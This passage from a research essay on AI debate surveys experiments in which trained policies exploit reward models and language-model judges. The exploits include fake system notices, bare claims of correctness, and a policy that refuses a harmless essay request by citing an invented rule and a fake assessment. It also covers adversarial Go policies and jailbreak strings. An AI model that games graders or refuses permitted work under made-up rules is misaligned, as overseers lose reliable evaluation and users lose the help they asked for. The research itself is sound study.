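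They compared several methods in a gold-model setup like Gao and colleagues'. An attack passed their stricter test if the target scored the answer above average while the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below. The results on new questions were, in per cent:

| Method | Basic test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8 | 0 |
| Changing the style of the text | 0 | 0 |
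| Ordinary training on the target's score, continued past its best point | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Training on disagreement between two reward models | 100 | 100 |

The third row, where the policy pursued only a high score, is the most relevant to debate. Bukharin and colleagues ran this training for three times as many steps as it took to produce the best policy. It still found few severe errors, though the last row shows that the reward model had many. Training against a judge can therefore miss weaknesses that a dedicated search finds.

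The answers that fooled the leading reward models included text without punctuation and text with random material in the middle. A critic could have pointed out either fault. After two rounds of adding about 1,000 such answers to the reward model's training data, the attack stopped working. Ordinary policies could then train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

Language-model judges are also vulnerable. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes attacks in which text added to an answer changes the verdict.

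### A weakness that self-play missed

Go is a useful comparison because, as in debate, players choose from a limited set of moves and one side's gain is the other's loss. The strongest Go programs learn by repeatedly playing against themselves. In theory, an idealized form of this self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The hope that debate will favour truth also rests on a theorem about ideal players.

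In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how far a real program falls short of this ideal. They froze KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not see its parameters. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to the latest KataGo, training started against older, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

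Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to prevent early passing and trained a second adversary.

The next adversary exploited a deeper weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million.

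The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to amateurs. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the strategy and beat a highly ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

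KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without correcting this weakness. In self-play, a program learns only from positions that its own style of play produces, and its opponent misjudges those positions in the same way. A program that never tries to trap a ring therefore gets no practice defending one. The adversary was rewarded for anything that beat one particular network, so it could settle on a strategy that would fail against almost any other opponent.

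### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined whether developers could remove the weakness once they knew about it. KataGo's developers had already begun starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The updated program never lost to the original adversary, but the adversary won 92% of games after further training that took 8% as much computation as the defence. Another adversary, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo, won in a different way, by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

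Tseng and colleagues then alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The resulting program could beat the eight adversaries it had trained against. The ninth adversary, which had used 26% as much computation as the defended program, still won 42% of games when that program searched 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary trained with less than 5% as much computation won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

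They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, and trained the new program on games against itself. It reached the level of top human players but still lost to a ring attack in 78% of games, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. This makes the network design an unlikely cause of the weakness and self-play a more likely one.

The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Adam Gleave, who worked on both Go papers, describes him as "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against the misuse of AI.

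The Go results are also a reason for caution about the reward models that resisted attack after two rounds of retraining, because KataGo's defences looked complete too before someone trained a new adversary against them.

### Which Go player a debater resembles

A debater resembles KataGo in that it learns by playing against itself. Irving and colleagues defined debate as self-play, and Kenton and colleagues, for example, trained a single model in both roles. When the judge is frozen, the debater also resembles the adversary, because it gains reward from whatever changes the verdict.

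Fixed rules decide who wins a game of Go, so a player can win undeservedly only by fooling its opponent, whereas a debater can also fool the judge. For this reason, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, rates debate as having a high risk of exploitation. It rates the trained model's incentive to exploit its overseer as high and its ability to do so as medium, and describes these ratings as subjective.

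KataGo had no help against the adversary, so the Go experiments apply most directly to the single-player baseline, where the judge has no critic. They suggest that a debate judge will also have weaknesses that training can find, but they don't measure how often a critic would prevent a wrong verdict.

The Go results give a reason to worry about the critic. In games it lost to the ring attack, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A critic that shares the proposer's parameters may also share its blind spots, and so might accept a mistake that an outsider would notice immediately. A critic with different training could help, though different Go programs shared the ring weakness.

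This kind of failure differs from obfuscation because KataGo misjudged a losing position, while in Barnes and Christiano's cases both debaters know that the conclusion is false. An amateur can spot an endangered ring, and KataGo could learn to defend against particular versions of the attack, but more debate practice will not easily teach a critic to factor RSA-2048.

### Existence, discovery and meaning

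Exploits almost certainly exist for any learned judge. There are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts of 200 tokens, so if a judge misjudged one in a trillion of them, about 10⁹²⁸ would fool it. We can therefore infer little about what training will produce from the fact that exploits exist.

Whether training finds an adversarial input depends on how it searches, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy has produced. Suppose the starting policy has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing each token of an unreadable 20-token string. It would produce the full string about once in 10⁸⁰ answers, so training would never find it by luck. Training can find an exploit much more easily if it can reach it gradually, as with the drift towards confident answers. Gradual changes can also lead away from ordinary language, as the random text in Bukharin and colleagues' experiment shows.

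A search may find an exploit that is not an argument. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) contrasts the unreadable strings that gradient searches produce with the ordinary conversation that an attacking language model writes. Some of Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks were also readable, imitating official instructions or presenting a request as fiction. Such text is fluent but gives no reasons to believe a conclusion, and neither do the nearly empty answers that some language-model graders accept.

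A critic who notices a meaningless string or a false instruction can quote it and explain that it has nothing to do with the question. If the judge is too badly affected to use that explanation, the remedy is a more robust judge. With an obfuscated argument, the judge can understand every sentence and still reach the wrong verdict. Making the judge more robust to strange inputs would not help, because it lacks information that the critic doesn't have either.

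Adversarial strings and obfuscated arguments should also transfer differently. Zou and colleagues' strings worked on most attempts against some chatbots and almost never against Claude, because they depended on details of particular networks. An obfuscated argument should work on any judge, human or AI, that trusts a long argument when nobody has found a flaw in it.

The discreteness of text thus gives debate limited protection. It makes gradients less useful, but reinforcement learning doesn't need gradients through the text and already finds readable attacks that work on several models. However, to get a forbidden reply, a high score or a won game, the attacks in these experiments only had to change the response of one network or a few similar ones. Finding an obfuscated argument is harder, because the debater must also find a set of subclaims whose flaw a capable critic can't locate.

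## Language-model graders exploited during training

Searches designed to fool a judge usually succeed, but debaters would be trained only to win. Experiments that train a policy on a language model's grades are better evidence of what policies learn in ordinary training. The policies in these experiments had no opponent, so they correspond to the single-player baseline.

### Judges that score at once

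*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) compared two kinds of judge. A non-reasoning judge scores an answer immediately, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. Reasoning judges do better on standard tests of judging, but nobody had systematically checked whether they are also better to train against.

Like Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used a large model as ground truth. This gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, each against one of these smaller judges. The tasks were general requests, many with no checkable answer. The gold judge scored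 the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests but never supplied their reward.

Liu and colleagues had already added a defence to the judges' instructions because policies in trial runs had started writing text aimed at the judge. They marked where each answer began and ended, and told the judges to rate any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. Most earned the top score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty at four strengths, and the policy hacked that judge every time.

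They also gave the largest judge a rubric for each request, a list of criteria for a good answer that the gold judge had written. The rubrics raised this judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement, but policies hacked it as before.

### One strategy that fooled stronger judges

The results looked much better with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and ended very high. A developer who saw only these curves would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

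Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that the policy consistently used the same strategy. It refused harmless requests, such as one for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, and claimed that a rule forbade them. The rest of its output imitated text from outside the answer. This text signalled that the answer was over, praised the refusal and stated an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

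In the essay case, the gold judge's written reasoning treated the invented rule as real, called the refusal correct, and concluded, "There's no adversarial content."

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on creative writing. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, both far more capable models. But the same policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical questions, and the other two policies did worse than the Llama policy.

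Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy against a reasoning judge that picks the better of two answers. The policy wrote several answers to each request, and each answer's reward was the share of the others that it beat. This policy scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder questions. It had learned to expand the user's request with requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

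This version resembles debate in that one answer could gain reward only if another lost it. But the answers could not reply to each other, and none was rewarded for pointing out that the user had never asked for the extra requirements, so competition alone gave no protection.

### What the reasoning judges had learned

Accuracy on ordinary answers does not explain why the two kinds of judge produced such different curves. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 for agreement with the gold judge, slightly below the largest non-reasoning judge's 87.8. A developer choosing between them by that measure would have picked the non-reasoning judge, but the gold judge's scores for policies trained with that judge later collapsed.

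How the judges were trained made more difference. Liu and colleagues first trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then to match its scores. When they left out the imitation stage, policies hacked the reasoning judges in much the same way as the non-reasoning ones. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens per answer did worst, those that wrote about 200 did better, and those that wrote nearly 1,000 did best.

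Liu and colleagues concluded that supervising a judge's reasoning, and not only its final scores, can be critical. But their results may also have arisen because a judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning copies its blind spots too, so whatever fools the copy also fools the original. The reasoning judges would then be just as exploitable as the others, but the gold judge's scores would not show it. The results with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters and was presumably a poorer copy, are consistent with this explanation. The gold scores of policies trained with that judge eventually fell, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

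Copying cannot fully explain the weakness, because GPT-4.1 had no role in training the judges. Some of the weakness must be common to models from different developers, or at least to several OpenAI models, since OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge.

### Wrong answers that look right

Errors in mathematics can be harder to notice than a refusal to write a harmless essay. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The same model judged the answers without seeing the correct ones, and training favoured the answers it accepted over those it rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer the problems without its usual reasoning.

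After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate did not inflate this way, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the inflation.

Zhou's explanation is that a judge who sees a finished answer scores how plausible it looks. A simple formula shows when this does most damage. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and m the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, which exceeds the true accuracy by

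(1 − a)f − am.

This gap can never be larger than 1 − a. At 20% accuracy, the judge could overstate the policy's success by up to 80 points, and did so by 74. When Zhou let the policy reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was 9 points. Judges are therefore easiest to exploit on problems the policy usually gets wrong, including the hard questions for which developers would most want a method like debate.

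The errors also fooled judges that had not taken part in training. Zhou showed them the policy's wrong answers from before and after training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44 | 55 |

During training against the panel, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The Qwen3-14B judge, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

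When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy judging its own answers, only three of the five runs showed the same inflation.

Zhou cut the judge's false-positive rate on these problems to 1.2% by making it write down its own answer before using the policy's. Telling it to recompute the solution left the rate at 72%. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it had been accepting errors it could detect.

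Having a judge commit to its own solution first depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. On programming problems, Zhou let judges pick from 16 candidate programs and compared their verdicts with hidden test results. Committing first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 points to 23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the overestimate grew from 59 points to 64. Debate is meant for questions the judge cannot answer alone, so the judge would have no reliable answer to commit to. Zhou describes debate as a distinct mechanism, and these results do not cover it.

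### How much judge size matters

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied the judge and the policy separately on the same mathematics problems. The experiment covered 12 policy-judge pairs, with policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and frozen judges that did not see the correct answers. The policy's average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any pair, although the judges accepted more and more answers. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain.

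Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start. For the smaller policy, the judges' false-positive rates then changed as follows:

| Judge | Before training (%) | Steps 101–150 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 47 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43 | 99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 76 |

Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to exploit, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but size was a poor predictor across families. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge ended up accepting nearly twice as many wrong answers as the Qwen judge of the same size, and slightly more than a Qwen judge less than half its size.

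Alternatively, the gap between judge and policy may matter more than the judge itself. Kenton and colleagues reported that hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang compared a judge six times the size of its policy with one five times the size. If the gap determined how quickly a policy fooled its judge, fooling the first judge should have taken at least as long, but it happened 3.5 times sooner. However, 12 pairs were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a weak judge facing much stronger debaters.

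In one of Wang's examples, a problem asks how many pictures three children drew in total. The policy correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted this answer, though a critic would only need to redo one addition to find the error.

### Grading by rubric

Rubrics might make judges harder to fool, because checking whether an answer contains a particular fact is easier than rating its overall quality. Rubric criteria resemble subclaims in a debate in this respect, but they are fixed in advance and no critic chooses which one to examine.

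In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions. Either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, decided which rubric criteria each answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judge's decisions, but its verdicts did not affect the reward.

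Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it did not grow, staying between 15% and 28%. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge on medical questions about as much as the smaller policy did.

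The strong judge was the model Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge, and their policies eventually fooled it almost completely. So it may have stayed steady in this experiment only because the policy had not found a severe exploit.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of the criterion. In the second, the judge credited something the answer only implied. In the third, the judge accepted a related point in place of the required one. The proportions barely changed during training or between judges, so the policies were causing more of the same errors rather than subtler ones. A critic could point out any of these errors by naming what the answer was missing.

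A more accurate judge did not fix faults in the rubrics. After the policy's medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original policy's answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalized false statements. In a debate, the critic could point out a false statement that no rubric mentioned, but the judge would have to be free to take it into account.

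Removing grading criteria at random reduces this kind of exploitation but does not stop it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies against GPT-4o-mini and checked them with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points.

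Their results, like Gao and colleagues', give no sign that larger policies exploit a judge more. Late in training on medical questions, the two judges' scores differed by 50 points for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, 47 for one with 4 billion and 40 for one with 8 billion. The gap may be smaller for larger policies partly because they write better answers.

### Which errors training reaches

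In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) concluded that how badly training goes depends more on whether a policy can learn to trigger a judge's errors than on the judge's overall error rate. In one study they describe, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when none were reversed. In another, a grader wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic fell from 86% to under 1%.

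Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge to see which ones a policy would learn to exploit. They added a reward bonus for answers with a chosen feature, such as particular words, self-praise or a certain layout. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses a related measure, exposure, to estimate before training how many rewarded answers per step an exploit would yield.

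Chance also affects whether a policy learns to exploit its judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that appeared by accident in one of 16 training runs. After about 400 steps, a policy began to fill its answers with headings, bullet points and invented background sections. GPT-4o, which was given the right answer to each question, then marked 31% of the policy's answers to a set of factual questions as correct, although only 7% contained the right answer. Su switched to a much shorter set of grading instructions and did not see the problem again in many later runs.

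These findings make Liu and colleagues' result more striking. Their policy combined a refusal, an invented rule and a false assessment into a strategy that nobody had designed, rather than just drifting towards longer or more confident answers. This strategy beat judges much stronger than the policy. The result is good evidence for the first step of the inference from hacked judges, that optimization finds a judge's errors even when they are elaborate. It also shows that a judge can still be exploited after several hundred uneventful training steps.

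### What a warned reader would notice

A person who knew about the refusal strategy would recognize it at once, because the user's request contains no such rule and the supposed assessment is part of the policy's own output. Finding the flaw doesn't require expertise or a search through a long argument.

Models can sometimes recognize such tricks too. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a policy learned during training to claim that it had met the rubric without supplying the content. In one case it described a physics derivation instead of giving it, and still received full marks. A keyword search found such claims in 75% of its answers. When the same judge regraded those answers with instructions not to credit such claims alone, the policy's overall score fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

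In the experiments with planted flaws, an AI agent compared outputs from different stages of training without seeing how the reward was built. It estimated when exploitation began to within about 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six cases.

Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the refusal strategy, but the judge still failed to detect the pattern. A panel of judges would not necessarily help either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

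Recognizing an exploit and persuading the judge to reject it are therefore separate problems. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the gold judge would change its verdict if a critic quoted the invented rule and pointed out that the user never mentioned it.

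## Predicting which judge flaws a policy will find

Most learned judges have many flaws, but a policy typically exploits only one or two of them, and testing the judge does not always reveal which. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using judges that were given the correct answer and checked whether the policy's answer matched it. In tests, one small judge accepted answers made only of symbols, such as a lone "{", 24% of the time, yet the policy trained against it did not exploit this flaw. Fine-tuning a copy of this judge made it more accurate on ordinary answers, but when the policy was trained against the copy, it began to answer with "{" or long strings of gibberish after about 450 steps.

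In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin proposed that training can teach a policy to exploit a flaw only if the policy already triggers it often enough to collect rewards. If the same holds for debate, the danger from obfuscated arguments depends partly on how often debaters produce them before training starts.

### Counting rewards before training

Lyu and colleagues call their measure exposure:

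exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of responses the policy writes in each training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of a given pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. The product Npf is the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time would earn about three rewards per step.

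Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, most of them from tests by Huang, Zeng and colleagues. The patterns included "{", gibberish, the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, a fake system notice, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. None contained mathematics. To measure f, Lyu and colleagues submitted an example of each pattern as the answer to 471 problems. To measure p, they sampled 4,000 responses from the starting policy.

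The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted them all would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, and policies trained from this natural starting point showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

### Seeding the patterns at three doses

To test whether p matters, Lyu and colleagues changed it directly. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some of them with the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Comparing different judges and policies would not have settled the question, because p and f could rise together if a judge happened to accept the formats that policies favour.

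They divided the patterns into three groups and gave each pattern a dose of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, depending on its group. They rotated the doses across the groups to create three starting policies, so that every pattern received every dose once. The judge's false-positive rates stayed the same throughout. If only the judge's flaws mattered, the same pattern should become the most common whichever starting policy they trained. If the starting rate also mattered, changing the doses should change which pattern became the most common.

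Each run lasted 300 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 32 problems, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. Every ten steps, Lyu and colleagues checked 200 responses against the correct answers. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted responses had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row. The 36 main runs covered seven judges and two difficulty levels, and included three runs without seeding.

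### Which pattern came first

Policies exploited their judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploited pattern had the highest exposure, which is the product of its false-positive rate and its starting rate. It had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest starting rate in two, including one run where it had both. In the other five runs, it had neither.

The false-positive rate was still a good predictor of whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 94% of the time. Many of these comparisons were easy because one judge almost never accepted any of the patterns. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict whether a pattern would be exploited.

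Exposure also explains the puzzle in Huang, Zeng and colleagues' results. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

A more direct test used only two patterns at a time, which together replaced 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. One pattern had the higher starting rate and the other had the higher false-positive rate. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. They tested three pairs twice each, and the first run of each pair looked like this:

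| Pattern | Starting rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13 | 61 | 3.33 | Yes |
| Unsupported claim of proof | 0.59 | 90 | 1.35 | No |
| "{" | 2.46 | 69 | 4.33 | Yes |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66 | 86 | 1.46 | No |
| Unsupported claim of proof | 1.40 | 90 | 3.23 | Yes |
| Fake system notice | 1.87 | 30 | 1.43 | No |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. The unsupported claim of proof came first when it was more common but not when it was rare, although the judge accepted it equally often in both cases.

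Fixing a single flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. Among the 21 runs that used seeded policies and hard problems, 13 had a pattern at or above this level, and exploitation followed in 12 of them. It followed in none of the other eight. Patterns with higher exposure also took off sooner. If x is exposure and t is the step at which exploitation began, the fitted relationship was

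ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. An exposure of 2 gives about 140 steps and an exposure of 4 gives about 70. By the time exploitation began, the leading patterns had each collected between 234 and 804 rewards. This suggests that a pattern needs a few hundred rewards to take over, and that the figure of 1.92 partly reflects how long the runs lasted.

### Why exploitation needed hard problems

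Lyu and colleagues sorted problems into hard and easy sets by how often the original policy solved them. About 17% of that policy's answers were right on the hard set and 76% on the easy set. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, and on easy ones the policy didn't exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), explains much of this difference. GRPO compares the responses to a single problem with one another. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

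√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

An accepted response has an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts out of eight, but 0.5 if the judge accepts six. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so the advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem.

An exploit also gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response. A pattern that works 61% of the time easily beats a typical attempt at a hard problem, but on an easy problem the policy does just as well by trying to solve it. Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this by replacing f with

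(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy. The adjusted score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it gave low scores to common patterns on easy problems.

The hardest problems may be especially risky. As *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out, a group whose responses all receive the same reward teaches the policy nothing. If the policy never solves a problem and the judge rejects every honest attempt, the policy can learn from that problem only when the judge rewards an exploit.

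The hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But other experiments also suggest that difficulty matters. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems with flawed tests. Policies trained on easy problems first and hard ones later began cheating earlier than policies trained under many other orderings. This may be because correct solutions become rare late in such a run and offer little competition to cheating.

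In debates on hard questions, honest arguments may seldom win, and GRPO would then give a larger boost to a dishonest argument that does.

### When a second pattern takes over

Exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, but not which one it ends up exploiting. In six runs, a second pattern became common after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first.

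For example, one policy in the two-pattern test began exploiting "{" at step 40. Soon most of its responses consisted of "{", which the judge accepted about 69% of the time, so "{" no longer had much advantage over the policy's typical response. "Thought process:" still had an advantage, because the judge accepted it 86% of the time. Its use rose sharply at step 50, and it had replaced "{" by the end of the run. Its exposure before training was only 1.46, below the level that any pattern in the main runs had needed.

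A more reliable exploit can displace a common one only if the policy still occasionally produces the more reliable one. In another run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had disappeared from the policy's responses by the time it could have become more frequent, and the common pattern remained dominant.

A policy might similarly learn crude exploits first, then abandon them for long, obfuscated arguments that fool the judge more reliably. In a debate, a critic who points out the crude exploits would have much the same effect as blocking them, and would leave more reward for exploits the critic cannot point out.

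### An estimate for obfuscated arguments

Lyu and colleagues did not study arguments or debates, so applying their threshold to obfuscated arguments is an extrapolation. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of obfuscated arguments. With 256 responses per step, reaching an exposure of 1.92 would take a starting rate of

1.92 / (256 × 0.9) = 0.0083

or about 0.8% of responses. If the judge accepted only 45% of these arguments, the required rate would double.

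Nobody has measured how often untrained debaters produce obfuscated arguments. Li and colleagues note that a debater can produce them efficiently, but this does not mean that untrained debaters often do. If the rate were one in 10,000, which is close to the natural rate of all 14 patterns combined, exposure would be about 0.023, roughly 80 times too low. The timing formula would put the start of exploitation at about step 14,000, but that is far outside the range of the data the formula is based on.

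On this estimate, ordinary training would be unlikely to find obfuscated arguments within a few hundred steps. But the estimate assumes that training must find each argument whole and that a threshold from one small policy applies to much larger ones.

### Larger batches and stronger models

All of Lyu and colleagues' runs used 256 responses per step, so we can't tell from them whether a pattern needs a certain number of rewards or a certain share of the batch. If the number matters, a starting rate of about one in 3,800 would be enough with the 8,192 responses per step that Huang, Zeng and colleagues used. But GRPO averages over the batch, so each response has less influence in a larger batch. If the share matters, the required rate is still 0.8%.

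Huang, Zeng and colleagues' policy discovered its exploits without seeding. On two other sets of problems, its rewards diverged from its true performance after about 400 and 200 steps. The researchers did not report how often it produced the patterns beforehand. If it did so as rarely as Lyu and colleagues' policy, and the judge accepted 63% of them, it would have collected about 0.6 rewards per step. The timing formula would then predict exploitation around step 500, close to what happened on the first set of problems. This is only weak evidence for the number of rewards over the share, because the policy had received no training in following instructions and may well have produced gibberish more often than Lyu and colleagues' policy did.

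In Deng and colleagues' experiments, cheating also tended to come earlier when the policy wrote more responses to each problem. How often a policy cheated at the start did not alone determine when cheating became dominant. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point, and repeated runs with identical settings differed.

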